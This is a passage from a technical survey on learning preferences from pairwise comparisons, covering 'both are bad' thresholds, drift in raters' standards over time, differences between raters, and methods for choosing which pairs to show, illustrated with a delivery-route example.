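
All three methods used the same reward model, so the 70% reduction comes from raising the threshold. Rho and Lee did not test training a reward model on plain choices and then setting a threshold from a few ratings. The experiment therefore shows that a zero point is useful, but not that "both are bad" answers are the best way to get one.

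### Why not to rebalance the data

Machine-learning engineers often even out the classes in their data, for instance by dropping examples of a common answer. Rho and Lee warn against doing this with rejections, because the share of rejections is what fixes the zero point. If an answer makes up a share Q of the real data and a share H of the altered data, every learned score moves by

log(H_choice / Q_choice) − log(H_reject / Q_reject)

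Suppose users reject 40% of pairs, and an engineer drops some of the rejections until they make up a third of the data. Plain choices then rise from 60% to 66.7% of the data. The resulting shift is log(0.667/0.6) − log(0.333/0.4) = 0.105 + 0.182, or about 0.29, so every solution whose score is between −0.29 and 0 now looks acceptable.

The damage grows with the size of the change. For the dispatcher who rejects 75% of pairs, cutting rejections to a third of pairs would raise every score by 1.79. Route A's score would rise from −1.6 to 0.19, and the program would recommend it even though the dispatcher nearly always turns it down.

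An engineer who knows both shares can subtract the shift afterwards. Choosing pairs by their measures, for instance by showing more routes that look promising, is also safe because the model takes those measures into account. Keeping or dropping a comparison according to its answer causes the problem.

Rho and Lee suggest using the rejection rate to judge how good the solutions are. A very high rate is a reason to improve whatever produces them. If users hardly ever reject a pair, the Bradley–Terry model may be enough.

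### Two solutions that are nearly the same

The outside-option model assumes that each added alternative gives the user another independent chance of finding an acceptable solution. If a dispatcher is shown one route with a score of 0, the model predicts that they will reject it half the time. Adding a second route with the same score lowers the predicted rate of rejecting both to a third, even if the routes differ by only one side street. A real dispatcher who dislikes the first route will also dislike a nearly identical one, so the rate should stay near a half.

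Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, trace this to the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This assumption says that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. In their example, people are equally likely to prefer dogs and cats. If "feline" is added as a third option alongside "dog" and "cat", the model predicts that only a third of people will choose "dog", even though their preferences have not changed.

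The error can reverse a ranking when users see more than two solutions. Xu and colleagues describe comparisons among one response from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. Users who preferred GPT-4's style split their votes among its three responses, so the fitted reward function gave GPT-3.5's responses higher scores even when a large majority preferred GPT-4's.

Showing only two solutions makes the ranking safer, but it doesn't protect the zero point. If a program always shows pairs of near-copies and the user rejects half of the pairs, the fit gives each solution a score of −0.69 when the right answer is 0. Similarity also affects how real people choose. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) fitted a model to Chatbot Arena votes in which a score gap counts for more between related competitors than between unrelated ones. It counts 1.37 times as much for two versions of a model, 1.26 times for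 two sizes and 1.12 times for other models from the same lab.

Adding near-copies of a solution elsewhere in the data can also change the scores. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved this for the standard regularised fit in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, and proposed giving less weight to solutions that closely resemble others. This weighting handles duplicates across comparisons, but it does not make two near-copies in the same comparison independent.

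Rho and Lee accept the assumption as a tolerable approximation for a fixed prompt. One can check it by comparing how often users reject similar and dissimilar pairs with the same predicted scores. If users reject the similar pairs clearly more often, the program could show more varied pairs or use a model in which the two solutions share part of their error.

### A chosen solution may still be unacceptable

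A user who chooses one solution over another does not necessarily find it acceptable. Under the outside-option model, the second dispatcher picks route A 15% of the time even though it is 1.6 points below the threshold. When Rho and Lee check their reward model against the recorded answers, they count every chosen response as acceptable and both responses in a rejected pair as unacceptable, but they describe these labels as a noisy stand-in for the truth.

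Besides making random errors, a helpful user may answer "A is better" when both solutions are bad, because that answer can still be true and is more informative. The program then learns the level at which the user gives up on ranking, which may be far below the level at which the user would accept a solution. NVIDIA's instructions describe the "neither" label as being for pairs where picking a winner is pointless, so its threshold is about as low as possible.

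### Rejections caused by a broken constraint

A dispatcher may reject two otherwise excellent routes because both exceed the legal driving hours. If driving time is not among the measures, the program can only account for the rejection by scoring both routes lower, so it will reduce the weights on the measures on which they did well. Including driving time does not fully solve this, because in a weighted sum enough punctuality can offset any number of illegal hours.

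*C-GLISp* (Zhu, Piga and Bemporad, 2021) learns constraints separately from preferences. It helps an engineer tune a controller, such as the one that steers an automated car. After each trial, the engineer says whether the new settings are better than the best so far, whether they are feasible, and whether the performance is satisfactory. The program fits a separate function to each of these three kinds of answer. It uses the closest trials to predict whether untried settings are feasible, and avoids settings that will probably fail.

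Zhu and colleagues compared this method with two that use only the preferences, in which an infeasible trial loses to a feasible one. Formulas, not people, supplied all the answers. On the test with the most complicated constraints, their method ended with a feasible solution in 96 of 100 runs, against 66 and 33 for the others. But its solutions were further from the optimum, the method having used some of its trials to find the boundary of the feasible region. The optimum was −0.584 (lower is better), and its median feasible result was −0.358, against −0.522 for the better of the other two.

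Another approach is to turn rejections into comparisons. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (Menn, Stenger and Trimpe, 2026) counts a rejected trial as a loss to every trial that the user has accepted. The user can reject a trial because a robot fell over or because they strongly dislike the result. In simulations where the program compared each new trial with the best so far, the method reduced the share of failed trials from 30% to 11%. On a real pendulum that had to swing itself upright, 4 of 20 attempts failed with the method and 8 of 20 without it. With a small weight attached, the figures were 6 and 8.

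This is easy to add to an existing program and needs no threshold parameter. It does need at least one acceptable solution at the start, because each rejected trial must be compared with an accepted one. Ten accepted and five rejected trials produce 50 comparisons from only 15 verdicts, so the program may become too confident. The method also does not distinguish an illegal route from a slow one. Any known rule should be a constraint in the solver, so that the user never sees a route that breaks it.

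### Rejecting both to avoid a hard choice

Researchers in marketing and health have studied "none of these" answers for decades, mostly in surveys where people choose between hypothetical products or treatments. Dhar (1997) proposed that people also choose nothing when they are unsure which option they prefer. If so, a user who can't decide between two good routes with very different strengths could answer either "tie" or "both are bad".

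Veldwijk, Lambooij and colleagues (2014), in *The Effect of Including an Opt-Out Option in Discrete Choice Experiments*, asked 781 Dutch patients with type 2 diabetes to choose between lifestyle programmes. Each patient answered nine questions with a "none" option and nine without. When "none" was offered, 21.6% of patients always chose it and 22.8% never did. The answers from these two groups, over two-fifths of the patients, bound the threshold from one side only.

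Patients with less education chose "none" more often, as did patients who saw the questions with "none" first. This order effect is hard to explain if the answer depends only on how good the programmes are. Veldwijk and colleagues did not ask patients for their reasons, and recommend that future studies do. A patient who always declines may not want a lifestyle programme at all.

It is less clear that the button distorts what the program learns about the weights. In the diabetes study, the relative importance of the measures was much the same with and without it, though the amount patients would pay for one kind of exercise plan differed. *Blood Donors' Preferences Toward Incentives for Donation in China* found no significant difference between the two kinds of question. But *Rejectable Choice Sets* (Parker and Schrift, 2011) argues that a "none" option affects how people decide even when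 they do not select it. A program should therefore not assume that choices made with and without the button are interchangeable.

### Choosing first, accepting second

A "both are bad" answer also doesn't show which of the two solutions was less bad. *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs* (Brazell, Diener and colleagues, 2006) proposes recovering this with two questions. The user must first choose one of the two solutions, and then says whether they would accept it.

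For the dispatcher with the threshold of 5.1, a single question about each of 100 pairs gives about 25 plain choices and 75 rejections. Two questions give 100 choices and 100 verdicts. If the dispatcher's impressions stay the same between the questions, the probabilities are

P(A preferred) = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

P(preferred route accepted) = (λ_A + λ_B) / (1 + λ_A + λ_B)

In this example, the dispatcher has a 60% chance of preferring route A and a 25% chance of accepting the preferred route. Multiplying these gives the same 15% for route A as the outside-option model. The 75% chance of rejecting both routes splits into 45% where A was the less bad route and 30% where B was. If the dispatcher reassesses the preferred route before answering the second question, 1 / (1 + e^−s) is the better formula for the chance of acceptance, which for route A is then 17% instead of 25%.

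Answers to the second question can also depend on things that don't affect the first. Hung, Liu and colleagues, in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis*, found that people applied a budget limit when asked whether they would buy a product, but not when asked which one they preferred. A program could then learn the weights from the choices and the limit from the verdicts, but it would miss this difference if it combined both answers into one score.

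The order of the questions affects the answers. *To Buy or Not to Buy* reports that when people first decide whether to buy anything, they rely more on judging each option as a whole, and features the options share have more influence on whether they put off buying. Asking the user to choose the better solution first keeps their attention on the differences between the two, which the weights depend on.

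Asking users whether solutions are acceptable straight after every choice may encourage rejections. *Improving Patient Preference Elicitation by Applying Concepts From the Consumer Research Field* describes a version that collects all the choices first and asks about acceptance later, but users then have to look at each solution again.

Health researchers have largely come to favor asking two questions. *Methodology to derive preference for health screening programmes using discrete choice experiments* strongly recommends this for surveys with a "none" option, and *Preferences and Willingness to Pay for Health App Assessments* used two questions because people may otherwise pick "none" to save effort. Two questions are the better default for one user and a few dozen comparisons, because the second question is short and the program has too little data to lose the ranking in every pair the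 user rejects.

### Wording the question

When "both are bad" is an option, users must decide for themselves what counts as bad. It is clearer to ask whether they would use a solution or a specific alternative. For example, the program could first ask the dispatcher "Which route is better?", with the answers "A", "B" and "no real difference", and then ask "Would you send a driver on this route, or hire a courier?" After a tie, it can ask the second question about each route separately.

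The alternative to the two solutions should be the same each time. Veldwijk and colleagues described "none" as a programme with no exercise plan, no weight loss and no cost, so that patients would not imagine different things. If the alternative does vary, for example because the courier costs twice as much on Fridays, the screen should show the price, and the program should let the threshold depend on it.

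The screen should also show the same measures throughout. The manual for Sawtooth Software's *Lighthouse Studio*, a survey program, notes that when questions show only some of the features, the appeal of "None" varies a lot with how many they show. It also advises using the share of "None" answers to compare groups of people, not to forecast how many would refuse in real life. A dispatcher who rejects a route on a screen, where refusing has no consequences, might well accept it when the van is already loaded.

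When the user declines the better route, a follow-up question can identify the reason: "It breaks a rule", "It isn't good enough" or "I can't decide". The first answer is a reason to add a constraint, the second is evidence about the threshold, and the third should leave the threshold unchanged. If there is room for only one question, the fourth button should read "Neither, I'd hire a courier".

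## How the standard for "bad" varies and changes over time

A single threshold for acceptable solutions can be misleading because a user's standard may change over time and between tasks, and different users have different standards. Suppose a program learns in January that a dispatcher accepts routes scoring at least 3.1, but by June the dispatcher wants at least 3.9. The program still ranks routes correctly because the weights in the objective function are the same. But it keeps recommending route A, which scores 3.5, even though the dispatcher would now rather hire a courier.

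### Rejections of AI models that had not changed

In a November 2026 study, Chen and colleagues, who also proposed the fixed-bar rule, looked for this kind of change in 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Each vote compared two unchanged models, meaning dated versions that the developer had fixed or models with published weights. Voters saw the models' names only after voting.

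The analysis gives each of the 2,231 pairs its own constant:

P(both bad) = constant for the pair + β × months since May 2023

β only measures how verdicts on the same two models changed, so new models joining the site can't create a trend. The estimate was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), when the average rejection rate was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, and the rejection rate rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Under the outside-option model, a rise of that size means the threshold rose by about 0.5 relative to the scores, more than the gap between routes A and B.

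Voters' choices between the models changed much less than their rate of rejection. From January to August 2024, rejections rose by 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of plain choices had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13). The result for 2023 is less clear, because the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, which had few votes and a small set of models.

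Meanwhile, the models on the site improved a lot. A typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against one from May 2023, counting ties as half a win. Yet voters rejected both responses in 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last, so the improvement doesn't show in the rejection rate.

### Other explanations for the rise

Rejections could also have risen because people asked harder questions, because companies ran the same models with different settings, or because the site's layout changed. Chen and colleagues re-estimated the trend in ways that limit each of these:

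| Votes or adjustment | Rise in rejections (points a month) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for language, code, mathematics and seven difficulty labels | 1.63 |
| Easy English questions without follow-ups | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Models with a stable response length only | 1.16 |
| Trend within the periods between edits to the voting page | 1.03 |

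The estimate ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 across all 28 versions of the analysis. Some of the checks are rough, because a new setting would often but not always change the length of a model's responses. The data also contain no text, so questions may have become harder in ways the labels don't record.

A change in who votes does not explain the rise either. Among 24,508 voters active for at least a month, the same voter's rejection rate rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. When the same voter judged the same pair more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes. Newcomers were also 1.25 points more likely to reject the same pair on their first recorded vote for each month later they arrived. Seeing a strong model in the previous comparison did not make the next verdict harsher, so the standard probably changes slowly.

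A "voter" here is an identifier that comes from a network address. People in an office may share an identifier, and someone who votes both at home and at work may have two, so some of the voters counted as new had probably voted before.

We also can't tell from the votes whether people raised their standards or checked responses more closely. Someone who has learned to spot invented references will reject a response they once accepted, even if their threshold hasn't changed. A higher threshold doesn't change the weights, but closer checking may increase the weight on accuracy. The flat trend in plain choices makes a large change in the weights less likely, at least in 2024.

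### Correcting for the shift with reference pairs

If the standard moves by the same amount for all solutions, a program can measure the shift on some pairs and remove it from the rest:

1. Store a set of reference pairs and never change them.
2. Mix them in with the new pairs every month.
3. Compare this month's rejection rate on the reference pairs with the first month's.
4. Subtract the difference from this month's rejection rate on the new pairs.

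Chen and colleagues tested this on 18 frequently judged models. For each model, they estimated the monthly shifts from pairs that did not include it, so that the correction would not remove a real decline in that model, and subtracted these shifts from the votes on the model's own pairs. The correction reduced the average trend from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. Before it, rejections rose significantly for 17 of the 18 models. Afterwards, they rose significantly for three and fell significantly for one.

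For a small example, suppose a delivery firm updates its route planner in the spring:

| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections of reference pairs | 20% | 30% |
| Rejections of new pairs | 25% | 33% |
| Rejections of new pairs, corrected | 25% | 23% |

By January's standard, the new routes are slightly better than the old ones. Dispatchers rejected the new routes 8 points more often than the old ones, but they also rejected the unchanged reference pairs 10 points more often than before.

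Subtracting percentage points can give impossible results, such as −4% for routes that dispatchers rejected 6% of the time. Log-odds avoid this, and under the outside-option model they rise one for one with the threshold. On the reference pairs, the log-odds of rejection went from −1.39 to −0.85, so the threshold rose by 0.54. Subtracting 0.54 from June's log-odds for new pairs (−0.71) gives −1.25, which is a rejection rate of 22%.

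Measuring the shift precisely takes many verdicts. With 50 independent reference verdicts in each month, the 10-point shift has a standard error of almost 9 points. The firm would need more than 900 verdicts a month to reduce the error to 2 points. Reusing the same pairs also reduces the error, because differences between pairs then cancel out.

Having each person re-rate a single item gives only a very noisy correction for changes in their standards. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 scientists rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The average rating rose by 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so the evidence for the drift claimed in the title is weak. The scientists' weights for qualities such as originality and clarity showed no significant change.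 In the second round, they also rated AI-written ideas that a system had selected using their first ratings, and these scored 0.29 higher than the earlier AI ideas. Subtracting each scientist's shift on the repeated idea turned that gain into a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. One scientist's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to be distinguishable from ordinary inconsistency.

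For a single user, several reference solutions close to the threshold would work better, because an excellent route and a terrible one will each get the same verdict every month even if the threshold moves.

The method also works when the judge is an AI model. *Who Drifted* (2026) proposes a fixed set of items with fixed human labels. Because the items and labels stay the same, any change in the judge's scores on them must come from a change in the judge.

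### When to keep the change

To find out whether June's planner is better than January's, the firm should hold both to the same standard. But to decide whether to send a driver or hire a courier today, the program should use today's threshold. If customers now expect two-hour delivery slots, the dispatcher's needs have changed, and adjusting the threshold back to January's would produce recommendations the dispatcher won't use. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting one measure against a fixed standard and another against the current one.

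A program can account for a changing standard by keeping one set of weights and giving each month its own threshold. Old answers still help to estimate the weights, without holding new solutions to an old standard. Changing standards also matter for AI training data, because a response that people accepted in 2023 might have counted as bad in 2024.

The dispatcher's choices of one solution over the other in the reference pairs can show whether a new threshold is enough. If the price of fuel doubles, the dispatcher may start to prefer economical routes to punctual ones, and no threshold can reproduce that change. The program then has to refit the weights and give recent answers more influence.

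### Different thresholds for different people

People can rank items the same way and still disagree about which ones are acceptable. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how AI models treat disability, four annotators rated a set of prompts for harm. They put the categories of harm in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of 15,383 posts that annotators had labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. In a separate test set, annotators disagreed on 68% of the offensive posts and 36% of the normal ones. This is consistent with people drawing the line in different places. But "offensive" sits between "normal" and "hate speech", so random mistakes would also cause more disagreement there.

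Pooling people's answers can produce a threshold that fits none of them. The dispatcher with a threshold of 3.1 rejects both routes A and B 29% of the time, and the one with a threshold of 5.1 rejects both 75% of the time, for an average of 52%. A program that assumes they share one threshold would put it at about 4.1. It would then withhold route A from the first dispatcher, who finds it acceptable, and recommend a route scoring 4.5 to the second, whose threshold is higher than that. If both routes scored 2 points higher, the program would also predict that the dispatchers reject both 13% of the time, when the average would be 17%.

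People often disagree about how to rank solutions too, and separate thresholds can't fix that. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 10,000 pairs of AI responses, each compared by four annotators. In 39% of the pairs, annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. In a sample checked by hand, the level of detail contributed to 38% of disagreements, while errors contributed to only 14%. Reward models trained on such data still scored one response clearly higher, much as they did when the annotators agreed.

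Choices pooled from several people may not fit any single score. If three dispatchers rank three routes A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, each dispatcher is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that giving a reward model more detailed features can make this worse, because the model can then tell more responses apart, which exposes more of these cycles.

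A change of judges can also look like a change in the solutions. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) studied 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI system. One reviewer worked alone until May, when a second joined and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. The raw average stayed flat from March to August, but after adjusting for the reviewers it rose by about 0.10 standard deviations a month. The adjustment was possible because both reviewers scored recordings from the same batches. It would not correct for a shift in both reviewers' standards, and detecting one would require having them rescore some old recordings.

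### Fitting a threshold with few answers

Estimating a user's threshold takes many answers, so a program can start from the average threshold of other users and adjust the estimate after each new answer. It does this with a normal prior, whose mean and spread it learns from the other users.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 1, the weights are already known, and a new dispatcher keeps judging pairs like routes A and B:

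| Comparisons | Rejections | Threshold from this user alone | Threshold using the other users too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 4.1 |
| 2 | 2 | Infinite | 4.7 |
| 10 | 8 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| 40 | 32 | 5.4 | 5.2 |

The same approach can learn personal weights. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) simulated users choosing between AI responses. A program learned from each user's choices and used what it learned to pick later responses for them. After 10 choices, it had gained 29% of the extra benefit that knowing the user's exact tastes would bring, and after 40 it had gained 58%. However, the simulated users' tastes never changed, and the real votes behind the simulation could not be used to separate lasting differences between people from changes in one person's taste between votes.

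When many people judge many tasks, a program can split the threshold into a part for the task and a part for the person. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends for ratings, does this. For a simple verdict on one solution, it becomes

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(quality − difficulty − severity))

where difficulty belongs to the task and severity to the person. Twenty people and ten tasks then need about 30 numbers instead of 200 separate thresholds. A version in *VetScore* (2026), which had annotators rate the potential harm of veterinary claims, gives each annotator a separate threshold for every step of the rating scale. Those thresholds differed substantially.

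Giving each person a single severity may be too simple. In the job interviews, the stricter reviewer gave scores 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other reviewer's on response delays but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure, and flagged critical failures less often. If judges are strict about different things, the model needs a separate severity for each judge on each criterion.

There is less evidence on how much thresholds vary by task. Fradkin and colleagues fitted the outside-option model to 115,396 Arena votes and let the value of rejecting both responses depend on the question. This value was 0.15 higher when a question was one standard deviation closer to the kind where long, heavily formatted responses tend to win. That difference would raise a rejection rate of 15% to about 17%. But they described each question with only three numbers, so they may have missed larger differences.

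For a single dispatcher, the program could add one adjustment to the threshold for urgent deliveries. If half of 50 comparisons were about urgent deliveries and the dispatcher rejected about 29% of pairs, the standard error on that adjustment would be about 0.6, even if the weights were known. The program could detect only a large difference, so it would be quicker to ask the dispatcher whether they judge urgent deliveries by a different standard.

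## Choosing which pairs to show

A dispatcher might answer 50 questions, but a pool of 10,000 solutions contains about 50 million pairs. For many of those pairs, the answer would add almost no information about the dispatcher's objective, so the program has to choose carefully which ones to show.

### Random pairs and repeated halving

The simplest rule is to draw pairs at random, which needs no model and gives answers that are representative of the pool. But if driver familiarity differs in only one of 100 pairs, a program that shows 50 of them at random has an even chance of missing that pair and learning nothing about the weight on familiarity. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, use a similar example to show that the error from random selection can grow with the number of available questions. Their method calculates in advance how often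 to ask each question. For a weighted sum of three measures, six different questions are enough, with some asked many times.

A program can also choose each pair based on the user's earlier answers. Ge and colleagues proved that if the user never errs, a program can find the weights by asking questions that each rule out roughly half of the remaining range for one weight. If punctuality's share of the total weight could be anywhere from 0 to 1, seven answers would narrow it to a range less than 0.01 wide.

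Halving questions get harder for the user to answer as the range narrows around the true weight, because each one compares two solutions that would have equal scores if the weight were in the middle of the range. For users who make errors, Ge and colleagues repeat each question many times and take the majority answer. This works only if the errors are independent, and a dispatcher who sees the same pair ten times will probably repeat the first answer.

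### Pairs that reduce the worst-case regret

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, judge each solution by the most the user could lose by accepting it, given all the weights that are still possible. This is its maximum regret, and the program recommends the solution for which it is smallest. Suppose only routes A and B are available, and the dispatcher's weights are either (3, 2, 1) or (2, 3, 1):

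| Recommended route | Loss if the weights are (3, 2, 1) | Loss if the weights are (2, 3, 1) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The program recommends A. A's regret is largest if the weights are (2, 3, 1), which make B better, so the "current solution" strategy asks the dispatcher to choose between A and B. If the dispatcher picks A, the program rules out (2, 3, 1) and the maximum regret falls to zero. In Boutilier's experiments, where the questions were about parts of the score instead of pairs, this strategy worked much better than always halving the largest remaining uncertainty, because some uncertain parts don't affect which solution is best.

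This approach guarantees that the user loses no more than the stated regret. Boutilier and colleagues report that some procurement clients wanted such a guarantee, not just a good result on average. The guarantee holds only if the user's answers are correct, because one wrong answer can rule out the true weights.

*Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models* (Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues, 2024) measured the harm done by wrong answers, using simulated users who chose among 1,000 options and answered wrongly 10% of the time. The table gives results for problems with three and six measures.

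| Rule | Questions asked | Found the best option | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 4.6 and 16.7 | 60% and 28% | 4.1 and 3.7 |
| Bayesian value of information | 12.1 and 35.9 | 97% and 100% | 2.6 and 5.5 |
| Most plausible weights | 10.7 and 35.9 | 100% and 100% | 0.04 and 0.04 |

The last rule, which is their own, keeps 4,000 random sets of weights and counts how many of the user's answers each set contradicts. It then shows the user the options that rank first under the sets with the fewest contradictions. A wrong answer counts against the true weights but doesn't rule them out.

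Only the best option counted as a success, so some of the failures may have been nearly as good. The simulated users were also as likely to err on an easy pair as on a close one. Real users find close pairs harder, so the simulations may underestimate how often they would err under a rule that tends to select such pairs.

### When both the model and the user are uncertain

A Bayesian program can choose the pair with the highest expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the weights. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ p·log₂ p. It is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the gain as a difference:

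gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer given the weights)

Written out over every set of weights w and every possible answer a, this is

gain = Σ_w Σ_a P(w) · P(a | w) · log₂[P(a | w) / P(a)]

where P(w) is the current probability of the weights w, P(a | w) is the probability of answer a under those weights, and P(a) is its average over all the sets. The answers can include a tie and "both are bad", as long as the model gives each a probability.

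H(answer) is the model's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The term subtracted from it is the uncertainty that would remain even if the program knew the weights, because the user finds the choice hard. If the two are equal, the program learns nothing about the weights from the answer.

Here are four pairs of routes, with the two sets of weights equally likely and ties following the Rao–Kupper model with θ = 2:

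| Difference between the routes | Gap under (3, 2, 1) | Gap under (2, 3, 1) | Chance of a tie | Model's uncertainty | User's uncertainty | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 better on punctuality, 0.1 worse on fuel | 0.1 | −0.1 | 33% | 1.585 | 1.583 | 0.002 |
| Route A against route B | 0.4 | −0.2 | 33% | 1.583 | 1.564 | 0.019 |
| Best on punctuality, worst on fuel, against the reverse | 1 | −1 | 27% | 1.571 | 1.385 | 0.186 |
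| 0.4 better on both | 2 | 2 | 15% | 0.934 | 0.934 | 0 |

A program that chose the pair with the least predictable answer would show the first one, where the three answers are almost equally likely. But the dispatcher can hardly tell those routes apart. A tie leaves each set of weights at 50%, and a plain choice raises the favoured set only to 53%. With the strongly contrasting routes in the third row, a plain choice raises it to 79%, and the expected gain is about 90 times as large as for the first pair.

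A tie can still be informative if the sets of weights predict gaps of different sizes. For example, if one set predicts a gap of 2 and the other a gap of 0, a tie raises the probability of the second set from 50% to 69%.

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with an older rule, volume removal, which selects pairs to rule out as many weights as possible. They proved that, without a tie option, asking the user to compare two identical solutions is an optimal question under that rule. In their example, a robot that can move at 0 to 10 metres per second asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1.

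In tests with 100 simulated users in each of four control tasks, choosing pairs by information gain led to faster learning, with or without an "About Equal" button. The formula used to model "About Equal" answers is the Rao–Kupper model in different notation. Learning from these answers worked better than discarding them in three of the tasks and made little difference in the fourth.

People also rated the information-gain questions as easier to answer, both in two simulations (fifteen participants) and with a real robot (twelve participants). In the simulations, they preferred the behaviour the program had learned from those questions. Participants in these studies had no "About Equal" button, so the evidence for using ties comes only from simulated users.

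### Questions that could change the recommendation

Information gain treats all uncertainty about the weights alike, including uncertainty that doesn't affect which solution is best. Boroomand and Wright (2025), in *Personalized Recommendations via Active Utility-based Pairwise Sampling*, instead choose the pair whose answer should most improve the final recommendation. For each possible answer, the program updates its beliefs and calculates how much better the new recommendation would be than the old one. It then averages these improvements, weighted by the probability of each answer.

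Suppose again that only A and B are available and the two sets of weights are equally likely. A has an expected score of 3.25 and B has 3.15. Asking about the strongly contrasting routes would raise the expected score of the recommendation by about 0.03, because the recommendation would change to B if the dispatcher chose the fuel-saving route. Asking about A and B once would not raise it, because A would still have the higher expected score even if the dispatcher picked B. The recommendation would change if the dispatcher picked B twice, so a rule that evaluates only the next question can undervalue a useful series.

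Guo and Sanner (2010), in *Real-time Multiattribute Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Pairwise Comparison Queries*, had already included ties in this kind of calculation. For each pair, their program computes how its beliefs would change after each of three possible answers (the first item, the second item, or indifference when the gap between them is below a threshold). It then averages the expected loss that would remain after each answer.

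With only 20 items, checking every pair took about 10 seconds per question. Checking only pairs that included the current best item took 1 second, and after the second question the full search always chose one of those pairs. The faster search was also among the best rules in simulations with 120 real PCs and 506 houses.

### Average score plus disagreement

These rules choose from a list of items, which a route planner doesn't have. Earlier methods for such problems called a solver to construct the solutions for each question, which could keep the user waiting. Defresne and colleagues generate a pool of 10,000 random solutions before the session. For routes, the program then works as follows:

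1. Sort the pool into five clusters of solutions with similar measures.
2. Pick two clusters at random.
3. From each cluster, take the solution with the highest value of (1 − γ) × average score + γ × disagreement.
4. Show the user these two solutions and refit the weights to all the plain choices so far.

A solution's average score is the mean of its scores under 25 fitted sets of weights, and its disagreement is the variance of those scores. At question t, γ, the share given to disagreement, is 1/t, so the first pair depends only on disagreement, and by the tenth question the share is 10%. At the end, a solver finds the best solution under the average of the 25 sets of weights.

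Defresne and colleagues tested this on two tasks. One was to configure a PC from seven components, with price as an additional measure. The other was to plan a route that may skip some stops for a penalty, with distance, duration, fuel, driver familiarity and total penalty as the measures. The program learned from 50 routing problems, and they tested it on 10 new ones.

Twenty simulated users with random weights each answered 100 questions. Regret here is the percentage of true score lost by using the program's solution instead of the best one. A user counts as satisfied if they are indifferent between the two solutions.

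| Task | Method | Regret | Questions to reach 10% regret | Satisfied users | Seconds to select a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | SetMargin | 4.9% | 62 | 75% | 1.9 |
| PC | Choice Perceptron | 6.6% | 51 | 55% | 0.54 |
| PC | Pool | 2.2% | 50 | 80% | 0.004 |
| Route, 10 stops | Choice Perceptron | 2.7% | 66 | 75% | 0.24 |
| Route, 10 stops | Pool | 0.5% | 20 | 100% | 0.001 |

SetMargin looks for weights that separate the chosen solutions from the rejected ones by the widest margin, but cannot handle the numerical measures of the routing task. Choice Perceptron pairs the best solution under the current weights with one that also scores well but has different measures.

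On the PC task, the pool method needed about as many questions as Choice Perceptron to reach 10% regret, and it satisfied only one more user than SetMargin. Its advantage was much clearer on routes. The pool method was also far faster on large problems. Choice Perceptron took 52 seconds to select a pair with 20 stops and exceeded the 300-second limit with 100 stops, where the pool method took 0.05 seconds. Generating the pool took up to 20 minutes, but this is done before the user arrives.

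Most of the benefit on the PC task came from the average score. Selecting pairs by average score alone gave a regret of 2.7%, compared with 8.0% for disagreement alone and 2.2% for the combination. Disagreement alone can lead the program to ask about poor solutions that the optimiser would never choose.

Defresne and colleagues also tried each way of selecting pairs with different update rules. The table gives the regret, with the number of questions needed to reach 10% regret in brackets.

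| Update rule | PC, Choice Perceptron pairs | PC, pool pairs | Route, Choice Perceptron pairs | Route, pool pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference perceptron | 6.6% (51) | 7.7% (67) | 2.7% (66) | 1.1% (29) |
| Structured perceptron | 14.6% (not reached) | 8.9% (69) | 12.1% (not reached) | 1.2% (22) |
| Maximum likelihood, latest answer only | 8.2% (90) | 4.9% (70) | 1.7% (39) | 0.6% (24) |
| Maximum likelihood, all answers | 8.6% (47) | 2.2% (50) | 1.4% (25) | 0.5% (20) |

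On routes, better pairs cut the structured perceptron's regret from 12.1% to 1.2%, despite its poor update rule. On the PC task, the low regret required both the new pairs and refitting to all the answers. Refitting with the older pairs gave 8.6% regret, and the preference perceptron did slightly worse with the new pairs than with the old ones.

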